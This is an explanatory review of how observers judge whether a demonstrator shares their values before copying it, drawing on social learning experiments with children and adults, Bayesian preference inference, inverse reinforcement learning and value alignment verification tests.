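# Learning from aligned and misaligned demonstrators: how an observer can tell whose values an observed agent shares

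## When does it matter whether the agent you copy shares your values?

Social learning is learning by watching what other agents do, instead of by trial and error. For example, a diner who cannot read the menu might look at what people at other tables have ordered. The diner is the observer, the agent that watches others and decides whom to copy, if anyone. The people at the other tables are demonstrators, the agents the observer watches, whether or not they mean to teach. Children, adults, fish, bees and chimpanzees all learn this way, and psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have built models of when it is useful.

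A diner who doesn't know the menu can copy another diner's order, but this can fail for two reasons. The other diner may lack competence, meaning the ability to get what he wants, whatever that is, because he doesn't know the menu either and is guessing. Or he may know the menu well and order a dish he loves, such as tripe, that the first diner wouldn't want. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) gives the example of a vegan, who has no reason to copy a committed carnivore merely because the carnivore knows the menu better. The person being copied must both be competent and want what the observer wants. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a friend who is worth following to a restaurant only if she knows a good one and is also hungry.

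Most research on whom to copy has dealt with competence. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals copy the successful, the old, the high-ranking and the prestigious (roughly, those whom others already pay attention to). These rules are crude. Children learning a skill prefer to copy an adult over a child their own age even when the other child seems to know more about the task, and Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. But the rules are all ways of finding someone competent. *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the experiments behind this literature, observer and demonstrator have commonly had the same payoffs, so a difference in goals could hardly make imitation go wrong.

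For many problems, it is fair to assume that the observer and the agent it copies share the same values. Every stickleback wants the spot with more food, and a mushroom that poisons one forager will poison the next. The assumption is not fair when people choose dinner, a career or a candidate, because they want different things. People might adjust by learning from experience whom to copy, though they would have to get some bad results first. In six experiments with 1,941 participants, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) found that people changed whom they copied according to the rewards they had experienced.

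### Reward functions and noisy choosers

To separate competence from values more exactly, researchers give each agent a reward function, a rule that assigns every outcome or action a number for how good it is for that agent. This function formally represents the agent's values or preferences, but it can also depend on the agent's abilities. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) mentions a stranger who eats something intolerably spicy and one who can cross deep water. The swimmer and the observer may both want to reach the other bank, but wading in is worth far less to someone who cannot swim. In the paper's gem-collecting experiment, an agent is aligned if its reward function is the same as the participant's and misaligned if it differs. A misaligned agent in this sense need not be hostile or know that anyone is watching.

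Nobody acts perfectly on a reward function, so the usual model is a noisily rational chooser, also known as a Boltzmann-rational one. If Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, the chance that it takes a is

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over all available actions b].

The number β sets how much more likely the agent is to choose a better action over a worse one. Suppose a woman's Q values are 2 for the risotto and 1 for the soup. With β at 0, she picks at random. With β at 1, she orders the risotto about 73% of the time, and with β at 3, about 95%. So β is one measure of her competence, while the Q values represent her preferences.

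β does not account for false beliefs. A woman who prefers risotto but wrongly believes it is off tonight will order the soup without hesitation, so Ying and colleagues compute the value of each action from the agent's beliefs. The formula also treats β as fixed, but someone still learning the menu chooses better as the weeks go by. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation in such cases. An observer who mistakes a beginner's errors for deliberate choices will infer preferences the beginner doesn't have.

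### The copying threshold

Suppose the menu has four dishes, worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points to the diner, who cannot tell which is which. Exploring alone means ordering blind and yields 5 on average. A competent aligned demonstrator orders the dish worth 10. A competent misaligned one happens to love the dish worth 2. If p is the probability that the demonstrator is aligned, copying yields on average

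10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p,

which exceeds 5 when p is greater than 3/8. The diner can be more likely wrong than right about the stranger's tastes and still do well to copy.

Suppose copying an aligned agent has payoff A, copying a misaligned one has payoff M, and exploring alone has payoff E. If A is greater than M, the observer should copy an agent when the probability p that the agent is aligned is greater than (E − M)/(A − M). It should therefore copy any agent if M is greater than E, since even misaligned agents make better choices than it would alone, and no agent if E is greater than A. Whether the agent shares the observer's values can change the decision only when E lies between M and A.

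The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the diner is in a hurry and the trouble of choosing lowers E to 3, the threshold drops to 1/8. This fits Kendal and colleagues' report that humans, bees, fish and monkeys copy more when learning alone is burdensome. If the wrong dish would make the diner ill, so that M is −10, and careful exploring still yields 5, the threshold rises to 3/4.

The demonstrator's competence changes the threshold for copying only if the diner can do better than a blind guess. If a demonstrator orders its favourite half the time and picks at random otherwise, copying an aligned one yields 7.5 and copying a misaligned one yields 3.5. For a diner who would otherwise guess blindly, the threshold is still 3/8, because the possible gain and the possible loss have shrunk in the same proportion. But a diner who can make out a few words of the menu, and so gets 6 alone,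 should copy a perfect chooser when p exceeds 1/2 and the less competent one only when p exceeds 5/8. Skill makes a misaligned demonstrator worse to copy, since a vegan would do better copying a carnivore who orders at random than one who always gets the steak.

Ying and colleagues used a treasure hunt to test whether people weigh copying in this way. Each of 222 recruits had to reach one of three chests, some of them behind coloured barriers, and passing a barrier required an amulet held by one of several wizards. A second, computer-controlled player knew where the amulets were. Participants knew this, but they did not know which chest it was after. At each step they could spend a few points to watch it move or more points to move themselves. The number of steps people chose to watch on each map correlated at 0.83 with a model that infers the other player's goal and compares the value of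 watching with that of searching alone. A strategy that compared the points each option would use, but always assumed the other player wanted the same chest, spent an average of 83.7 points a round, while people spent 77.4 and the full model spent 76.7. Since the other player's knowledge was never in doubt, most of that gap comes from assuming that its goal was shared. A player heading for a different chest was still worth watching if both chests lay behind a blue barrier.

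When the observer knows nothing about a particular stranger, p is the share of aligned agents in the group, which can be low. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used the ratings that 14,000 people had given to the same 100 jokes. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.11. Adopting a random person's ratings predicted which of two jokes someone would find funnier about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation can't be used as p in the formula, but it suggests that copying a random stranger's sense of humour helps very little. Following the whole crowd's opinion predicted more than 70% of pairs correctly for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people with unusual tastes.

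The same asymmetry appears when behaviour evolves over generations. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, simulated a mixed population of two groups and varied how far apart the best behaviour for each group lay. As that distance grew, selection began to disfavour copying people at random. The effect was stronger where individuals could learn accurately by themselves, and stronger for the minority. The arithmetic above explains why the minority was affected more. In a population split 70 to 30, a random demonstrator is aligned with a member of the majority with probability 0.7, which is above 3/8, and with a member of the minority with probability 0.3, which is below it. Copying the successful did not reliably help. In some runs one group earned more, so members of the other group who copied the highest earners mostly copied people whose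 methods did not work for them.

### Three meanings of "shares my values"

So far we have treated each agent as either aligned or not. There are at least three ways to define alignment, and they classify some real cases differently.

The strictest definition of shared values requires an identical reward function. This is too strict, because different reward functions can prescribe exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every number in the diner's reward function, for example, changes none of the diner's choices. Nor does it matter when the reward arrives if two people each get 10 points from a meal, one entirely while eating and the other 4 in anticipation on ordering and 6 while eating. Their totals are the same, so their choices are too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe the general form of this second change, called potential shaping, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation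 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Potential shaping assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor for later rewards. Along any course of action, the added terms cancel except for the one belonging to the starting state, which no choice can alter.

A third harmless change shifts reward between the possible results of a single action without changing its average. Suppose one diner gets 6 from the fish however it turns out, while another gets 10 on the cook's good nights and 2 on bad ones. If good and bad nights are equally common, both diners should value ordering the fish at 6. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies (complete rules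 for what to do in each situation) in the same order exactly when some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and such shifting turns one into the other. This equivalence can fail when the environment changes. If the cook starts having more bad nights, ordering the fish will still be worth 6 to the first diner but less to the second.

A looser definition of shared values considers only optimal behaviour. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) sought a kind of driving test that a human could use to check a robot's values. They count a rational robot as aligned with a human, in a given environment, if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Alignment in this sense can hold in only one direction. A diner who is equally happy with any vegetarian dish can safely copy someone who wants only the risotto, but the reverse is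 unsafe because the diner may order the curry. One good choice does not establish alignment either. An agent that is indifferent to everything, because its reward is always zero, may order the risotto tonight, but steak would have been just as optimal for it. Brown and colleagues also define a tolerant version, which accepts any behaviour whose value to the human is within a fixed amount of the best possible from every starting point.

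Copying a demonstrator who shares only your top choice works as long as the demonstrator always gets that choice. Suppose the diner ranks risotto over salad over steak, and the demonstrator ranks risotto over steak over salad. Their best choices match until the kitchen runs out of risotto. Then the demonstrator orders steak, but the diner would prefer salad. A noisy demonstrator will sometimes order steak even when risotto is available.

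The third meaning makes similarity a matter of degree and weights it by the choice at hand. Taylor-Davies and colleagues reason that the payoff from copying should grow with the demonstrator's competence multiplied by the similarity of the two reward functions. They score an agent's liking for each feature of the options from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as indifference, and add up over the features

|own score − 0.5| × (1 − |own score − other's score|).

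The first factor drops features the observer does not care about. A further switch sets a feature to zero if it does not vary among the present options. For example, a vegan diner rates meat 0 and chilli 0.9, Ann rates them 0.1 and 0.2, and Ben rates both 0.9. Over both features, Ann scores 0.57 as a guide and Ben 0.45, so the diner should copy Ann. In a vegetarian restaurant only the chilli counts, and the scores become 0.12 for Ann and 0.40 for Ben, so the diner should copy Ben even though he likes meat.

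This is the most useful of the three for a real observer, though its formula has weaknesses. The score never falls below zero, so multiplying by competence makes a skilled agent with opposite values look better than a clumsy one, even though the skilled one is worse for the vegan to copy. The formula also compares raw numbers, so a person who ranks dishes as the diner does but has milder preferences will look dissimilar, even though that person, if competent, would order the same food. Skalse and Abate show that raw distance can mislead badly. A reward function and a large multiple of it are far apart although they rank policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together although they rank policies in opposite orders. Their STARC metrics remove the harmless differences between reward functions before comparing them. A small STARC distance guarantees that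 an agent loses little by following the other's reward function instead of its own. This guarantee covers every policy in an environment, which is more than someone choosing one dinner needs.

### Similar tastes and common goals

Two guests who both love cake can still compete for the last slice. Written from each guest's own side, their reward functions are identical, with 10 for eating the slice and 0 for going without. When one guest takes the slice, the other gets excellent evidence that the cake is good but has none left to eat. The payoff of 10 for copying an aligned demonstrator therefore assumes that there is enough cake for both. Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments make this assumption, since their agents never occupy the same environment at the same time and each agent's actions affect only itself.

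Two agents can share a goal without having similar tastes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that watches a person in the morning and works out that the person wants coffee. The robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself. This distinction affects which choices an observer should copy. When a carnivore orders for a vegan guest, another vegan at the next table should copy the order for the guest and ignore what the carnivore orders for himself. A shared goal can also give the demonstrator a reason to teach. In the game the paper analyses, human and robot both receive the human's reward, so the human can do better by giving up some reward now to show the robot what matters. A stranger who only has the same tastes as the observer lacks that reason.

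## What can a demonstrator's own choices reveal about its values?

The copying threshold helps only an observer who has some estimate of p, the probability that a demonstrator is aligned. The obvious source of an estimate is the demonstrator's own choices. Suppose the diner tried both the lentil curry and the lamb on an earlier visit to the restaurant and much preferred the curry. When a stranger chooses between those two dishes, the diner can compare the choice with their own preference, which gives them direct evidence about the stranger's values.

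Researchers call the step from behaviour to a reward function inverse reinforcement learning, since ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour. The observer first lists candidate reward functions for the demonstrator and gives each a prior probability. It then works out how probable the observed choice would be under each candidate, which takes an assumption about how agents choose, such as the noisily rational formula given earlier. Finally it multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This last step is Bayes' rule. With just two candidates, aligned and misaligned, it reads

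P(aligned | choice) = P(choice | aligned) × P(aligned) / [P(choice | aligned) × P(aligned) + P(choice | misaligned) × P(misaligned)].

Suppose a diner who prefers curry to lamb watches a stranger choose between them, and initially thinks the stranger is equally likely to be aligned (prefer curry) or misaligned (prefer lamb). If agents choose their favourite 90% of the time, an aligned stranger orders curry with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.1. If the stranger orders curry, the probability of alignment rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. A second curry order raises it to about 0.99, while a lamb order instead returns it to 0.50.

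Now suppose the alternative to the curry is burnt toast, which nobody likes. Aligned and misaligned strangers both order the curry 90% of the time, so the diner's probability that a stranger is aligned stays at 0.50 however often the stranger orders it. A choice helps an observer tell the two apart when aligned and misaligned agents would probably choose differently. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of their probabilities of making that choice, which is 9 to 1 for curry over lamb and 1 to 1 for curry over toast.

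One match can be enough to justify copying a stranger, even when the prior is low. With the four-dish menu, the diner should copy when p exceeds 3/8, and a match with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 raises p to that level from a prior of only 1/16. The ratio is smaller if the stranger is less competent. If agents choose their favourite only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and the diner needs six matches in a row to get from even odds to above 0.90. The ratio also depends on what the diner takes "misaligned" to mean. If a misaligned stranger is one who doesn't care what they eat and so orders the curry half the time, one match from a 90% chooser raises p from 0.5 to only 0.64. On a menu of ten dishes, a misaligned stranger with a different favourite would order the diner's favourite about 1% of the time, so a single match has a ratio of 81 to 1.

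### Evidence that people reason this way

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether adults infer people's preferences from their choices. In their example, Alice picks a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have picked it for the cookie. Their model adds up the value of everything in each option, uses the noisily rational formula to calculate how likely each choice is, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from the choice made.

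In the first experiment, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. In one choice, someone took a single sweet X over single sweets A, B, C and D. In another, someone took a bundle of X, A, B and C over a single D. If every other sweet is worth 1 and β is 1, a chooser who values X at 3 takes the single X about 65% of the time, while one who values it at 1 takes it 20% of the time. Seeing that choice would therefore raise an observer's probability that the chooser values X at 3, rather than 1, from 0.5 to 0.76. Both choosers would almost certainly take the bundle, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so seeing that choice would raise the observer's probability only from 0.5 to 0.51.

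Participants ranked taking the lone X as the strongest evidence of loving X among all 47 choices. They put taking the bundle in the weakest third, even though someone who loves X is more likely to take the bundle than the lone X. An observer who considered only what someone who loves X would do would rank the bundle higher, so these rankings suggest that participants also considered what other people would do. The model's predictions agreed with the rankings. In a second experiment, participants compared pairs of choices, and the model predicted a result that earlier theories could not explain. In a third, participants did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers, which supports the noisy version of the formula.

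Jern and colleagues asked what someone else likes, but not whether the participant likes it too. Fawcett and Markson (2010), in *Children Reason About Shared Preferences*, tested this with 144 children aged about two. Each child watched two women react to four pairs of toys, each with a fun toy and a dull one. One woman always liked the fun toy and the other the dull one. The child then played with both toys, so the researchers could see which woman's taste matched the child's. Next, each woman offered a hidden toy, and later a hidden book. For a third of the children, these were the women's favourites. For another third, the women did not know what the items were, and for the rest, the women said they disliked them.

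Children tended to take the favourites of the woman who shared their taste. When neither woman knew what was in the containers, they chose at random. If they had merely come to like the matching woman, they should have preferred her container then too. The children also chose at random between the disliked items, although fully applying Bayes' rule would have led them to choose the item that the other woman disliked. They seem to have understood that they would probably like a like-minded person's favourite, but not everything that follows from a difference in taste. The women also smiled, frowned and said what they liked, so the children had more evidence than the women's choices alone.

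Young children do not seem to start out assuming that others share their tastes. *Toddlers and Preschoolers Understand That Some Preferences Are More Subjective Than Others* (Doan, Friedman and Denison, 2021) describes four experiments in which 224 Canadian two- and three-year-olds picked from sets of items what they preferred and what they thought another person preferred. Doan and colleagues report that the children never expected a shared preference more often than chance.

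Acting on someone else's goal is harder than noticing it. In *Taking account of others' goals in social information use*, Blakey, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) gave 190 children aged three to seven a game with two buckets of plastic carrots. The carrots in one bucket had orange felt inside, those in the other had a toy worm, and every child was looking for orange. A puppet drew a carrot, peeked inside without showing the child, and kept it or gave it away. The puppet was either a rabbit that also wanted orange, for about half the children, or a bird that wanted worms. A child should choose the same bucket as the rabbit if the rabbit keeps its carrot and the other bucket if it doesn't, and should do the reverse with the bird.

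The children drew the right kind of carrot in 60% of 570 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Seven-year-olds were right 70% of the time, and three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance. Whether the puppet wanted the same thing as the child made no detectable difference, but children did better when they had to switch buckets (69% correct) than when they had to copy the puppet (51%). Blakey and colleagues suggest that children may simply like to explore the bucket the puppet did not choose. Twelve adults got 33 of 36 trials right.

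These results do not contradict the success of the two-year-olds. Children in the puppet game were told the demonstrator's goal, so the game did not test whether they could infer one. They had to use that goal and the puppet's reaction to work out what was in the bucket, which they could not see into, and then apply the answer to their own search. Four-year-olds too did better than chance in trials where they understood the goals and read the puppet's reaction correctly.

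### Which reward functions fit the same choices?

There are infinitely many candidate reward functions, not just the two the diner has had to tell apart so far, and some of them will fit any behaviour equally well. Brown and colleagues, following Ng and Russell, define a policy's consistent reward set as all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The set always includes the indifferent agent's all-zero function and the rescaled and reshaped versions of any function that fits.

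An observer who assumes the agent is noisily rational can rule out the zero reward function fairly quickly. An indifferent agent would pick at random, so the chance of it choosing the risotto from a menu of two dishes ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Noisy choices therefore reveal how strongly the agent prefers an option, which perfectly optimal behaviour would hide. But other ambiguities remain. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the log of the ratio between two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference between their Q values, but behaviour does not determine the Q values themselves.

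An agent's behaviour depends on its rewards, its beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily it discounts the future. One survey covers work on this problem in machine learning and in a branch of economics that has studied it since the 1980s. It calculates that in a world with 10 states and 3 actions, these factors come to 321 unknown numbers, while complete knowledge of the agent's policy supplies only 20. One trivial solution always fits the data, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. On this account, a woman who often orders risotto finds ordering it rewarding in itself, regardless of what she is served. That predicts her orders perfectly until the restaurant changes its cook and the risotto is no longer the same.

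Economists usually rely on assumptions to choose among the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, or they fix the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, in every state. If the assumed reference value is wrong, the model can fit all past behaviour and still predict new behaviour badly. Watching the same agent in a different environment is better, when possible. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. For the diner, one evening watching the stranger in a restaurant with other dishes, or with the same dishes from a worse cook, can be more informative than another month of watching the same order. An observer can also make some predictions without identifying the full reward function, because they are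 the same under every reward function that fits the data. The stranger's next order may be one of them.

### False beliefs, missing options and biases

An observer who misjudges what an agent believes can misread its values. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew it was closed will conclude that the walker wanted a stroll. Similarly, if the observer thinks an agent could have taken an action that was in fact unavailable, the agent will seem to have a strong wish to avoid it.

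Suppose the diner watches a woman order soup from a menu that also has risotto, and again assumes that people order their favourite 90% of the time. If the diner takes for granted that she knows both dishes are available, the probability that soup is her favourite is 0.90 after one order and 0.99 after two. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that she wrongly believes the risotto is unavailable, in which case she always orders soup, and that nobody corrects her between visits. The probability that she prefers soup is then 0.77 after one order and peaks at 0.80 after two. It slowly falls with further soup orders, because a soup lover who knew the risotto was available would probably have ordered it at least once by accident. More soup orders of this kind cannot remove the doubt, so the diner needs to see what she orders when she knows that both dishes are available.

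Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied a case of this kind in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. In their mazes, an agent walks around large blue blocks to reach a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks have a light blue square, a "notch", that the agent can walk through. Some simulated demonstrators knew about notches, and others treated every block as solid. In two of the three mazes, demonstrators who didn't know about notches could not reach the pink goal, so those who preferred pink went to yellow instead. In the other maze, those who preferred pink took an open route to it.

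The researchers compared two ways of inferring what the demonstrator wanted. The standard method inferred only the rewards, assuming that the demonstrator saw the maze as it was. It gave high confidence to the wrong answer because two of three trips had ended at yellow. The second method inferred the rewards and the demonstrator's picture of the maze together. It calculated how probable the routes were under each combination of the two, such as "prefers pink and doesn't see notches", and got the preference right. When the demonstrators understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

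Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator realised that it could walk through notches and whether it preferred the pink goal. The participants' answers were much closer to those of the joint method. However, the question about notches suggested to participants that a demonstrator might be mistaken, so the experiment is good evidence that people can take such mistakes into account but weaker evidence that they think of them unprompted.

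Biases make an agent's values harder to infer even when its beliefs are true. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point to poor planning and to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh immediate drawbacks and rewards so heavily that a person keeps putting off what they meant to do. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random noise gave a very high probability that the writer didn't care about the paper. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave that a high probability. When the writer finally did the work on the ninth day, the noise-only model attributed the whole episode to extreme randomness, and its estimate of whether the writer cared returned roughly to where it had started.

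A theory of someone's values can predict their behaviour well and still make such mistakes. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that has the goal right but some of the details wrong could easily predict it less accurately.

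Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of demonstrators who are still learning. In one, the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, and in the other, the learner gradually settles into noisily rational choice. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's preferences and prove that no guarantee is possible for others. In both cases, the observer has to assume that the learner improves, because without some such assumption it would have no reason to give late choices more weight than early ones.

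### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observers cannot infer an agent's biases as well as its values from behaviour, however much of it they see, without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour and so contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Behaviour shows only what the two produce together, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who orders risotto whenever she can may love it and choose what she likes best, hate it and choose what she likes least, or have no preferences and a planner that produces risotto orders regardless.

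Each of these pairs reproduces her whole policy, so watching her order in more restaurants cannot provide evidence for one pair over another, although it did help with the ambiguities that economists worry about.

Preferring the simplest explanation fails, and most of the paper is about why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Turning "loves risotto and maximises" into "hates risotto and minimises" takes two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. The explanation with no preferences is close to the simplest possible, since it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a human has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong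 and Mindermann prove the claims about minus signs and empty preferences, but only for what they call reasonable programming languages. They conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this is often an acceptable approximation, but failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. Others treat biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would make much apparent irrationality rational. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach is extremely hard to carry out and assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution. They are more hopeful about a third approach, from a 2019 conference submission, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically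 biased agent.

All three responses assume something about how rational people are, so none refutes the argument, but they do make it less alarming. People constantly judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and they often agree with one another, so they must already share assumptions that let them make these judgments. The participants in Jern and colleagues' experiments apparently assumed that people mostly, but not always, choose what they like.

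The problem is also smaller for an observer deciding whom to copy than for a machine that is supposed to serve someone. A woman who loves risotto and chooses well places the same order as a woman who hates risotto and chooses what she dislikes. Another diner does equally well by copying either, since the meal is the same, but a waiter who wants to please the woman has to know which she is. The diner needs to know only when copying her aims would mean departing from her actions. If she orders a third glass of wine every night and regrets it every morning, for example, the diner needs to know whether the order reflects her values or a flaw in her planner.

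### Choosing what to test

An observer who can decide which choices to watch should pick those that agents with different values would make differently. Brown and colleagues' driving test for robots does this systematically. Their aligned reward set contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal for the tester too. It therefore excludes the zero function, under which every policy is optimal, unless the tester is also indifferent between all policies.

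To check whether an agent's reward function belongs to this set, the tester compares good actions with bad ones. In every state, the agent must strictly prefer each action that is optimal for the tester to each one that is not. The calculation becomes simple if both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, such as how spicy a dish is and how much meat it contains. Each comparison then places one condition on the agent's weights w′:

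w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

Here a is an optimal action for the tester and b is not. Φ(a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes a and then follows the tester's best policy, and Φ(b) is the same for b. An agent that meets all these conditions is certain to be aligned. Many of the conditions are redundant, so the test can be short. In one small grid world, the tester gives 50 points for reaching a goal and takes away 1 for each land square and 50 for each water square. The test there needs only two questions. The first is whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the second is whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

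A test can establish that an agent is exactly aligned if the agent truthfully reports its rewards or its preferences between whole courses of action. But Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish this when the tester knows nothing else about the agent. Their proof uses an agent that acts at random. If one of two actions is right in each state, such an agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a ten-question test. A longer test lowers that chance but never to zero. An agent that is nearly always right is more worrying, because one that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 questions without a mistake.

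The diner doesn't need certainty to decide to copy, only a high enough probability. Tests that don't aim for certainty can be quite accurate. In a simulated driving task, the researchers built tests from the answers of an artificial "human" with known preferences. The best tests sorted aligned from misaligned agents perfectly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

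According to the paper, two test environments can be enough to check approximate alignment across infinitely many others. Those environments must all have the same states and the same reward function for the tester, but they can differ in what actions are available and where those actions lead. The test uses the tester's rewards, scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In both test environments, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. In the first environment, α is slightly below the tester's reward for the current state, so an aligned agent should stay. In the second, α is slightly above that reward, so an aligned agent should gamble.

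For instance, if a dish is worth 0.6 to the diner and the margin is 0.05, an aligned stranger should keep it when the alternative is a 55% chance of the best dish on the menu and otherwise the worst, but should give it up for a 65% chance. These two answers show that the stranger's value for the dish is between 0.55 and 0.65. If the agent answers correctly in every state, its whole reward function is close to the tester's, and following it can reduce the tester's reward by only a limited amount in any environment. Checking a reward function against a known one takes two queries, while discovering an unknown one takes more queries as the number of states grows.

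Each "query", however, reveals the agent's complete policy in an environment, meaning its choice in every state. The tester must also know its own reward function exactly, be able to build any environment it likes, and face a rational agent that doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. The theorem's statement also omits an exception. The proof divides the agent's rewards by the gap between its best and worst states, which is impossible if the agent values all states equally. Such an agent has no reason to prefer staying or gambling, so it could happen to stay throughout the first environment and gamble throughout the second, passing both tests without caring about anything the tester wants.

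## Can agreement with a third agent replace direct evidence?

An observer can directly test whether a demonstrator shares its values only on choices where it knows its own preference, and it may never have seen the demonstrator make such a choice. Suppose a diner has seen Amir choose the curry over the lamb, as the diner would have. The two are now in a restaurant where the diner can't read the menu, and Clara, a stranger, keeps ordering what Amir orders. The diner can't judge Clara's taste directly without knowing whether these dishes are any good. But Amir seems to share the diner's tastes, and Clara seems to share Amir's, so Clara may share the diner's too. If so, the diner can copy Clara's orders when Amir isn't there.

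Clara's agreement with Amir is indirect evidence because it shows how she relates to another agent, not how her choices compare with the diner's preferences.

### The gem experiment

In a 2023 study of 150 people and gem-collecting agents, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas tested whether people infer an agent's values from its agreement with a third agent when they lack direct evidence. This was the hardest of three questions about whom to copy.

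In the easiest version, participants knew how many points they would get for a yellow gem and a purple one, but not where the gems were. A 2025 paper by Taylor-Davies and colleagues describes this task more fully and reports the same total. Participants lost a point for every step they took. They watched one agent go for yellow and another go for purple, twice each. Then, with the gems out of sight, each agent took a path and participants had to choose one too. In each of two rounds, 63 of 72 participants took the aligned agent's path, compared with the roughly 36 expected from guessing.

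In another version, participants did not know how much the gems were worth to them. To benefit from copying, they had to assume that an agent who shared their taste in familiar gems would also share their taste in new ones. The aligned agent was followed by 50 of 72 participants in one round and 55 of 72 in the other. Both results were well above chance, but clearly weaker than when only the location was hidden.

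The remaining version tested the inference about Clara by having participants choose between unfamiliar agents that they knew only through other agents. The first time, 52 of 78 participants followed the agent whose links to the others marked it as aligned, and the second time, 41 did. Guessing would give 39 on average. If everyone guessed, 52 or more would follow the aligned agent in about two of every thousand experiments, while 41 or more would do so in over a third of them. There is therefore decent evidence that some people made the inference the first time, but hardly any evidence that they made it the second time.

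Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas suggest that the result may be weak because some participants were curious to try the other option. Blakey and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the children who preferred the bucket that the puppet had not chosen. This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to the gems of unknown value, where participants had just as much to find out. The two counts for those gems differed by only five people.

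The participants' own accounts suggest a simpler explanation. Only 16 of the 78 described using the agents' links to one another, while 53 mentioned choosing randomly. If those 16 always followed the right agent and the other 62 chose at random, about 47 people would follow the right agent in each round, close to the actual average of 46.5. With 62 people choosing at random, the counts in two rounds would differ by 11 or more about 6% of the time, so the drop from 52 to 41 is a bit large for chance but doesn't require another explanation. People can't always describe what they are doing, and some who said they chose randomly may have done so in only one round. Still, it seems that roughly a fifth of the participants made the inference and most of the rest did not.

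Some observers may have failed to notice who agreed with whom. In *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children's Social Preference Inferences?* (2026), children predicted whom another person would like. They used shared likes and dislikes of toys as a clue only if they had correctly identified who shared them, but they used a shared sequence of movements whether or not they could identify who had made the same movements. The children were predicting someone else's friendships, not deciding whom to copy, but the result suggests that agreement about likes and dislikes does little to help an observer who hasn't kept track of it.

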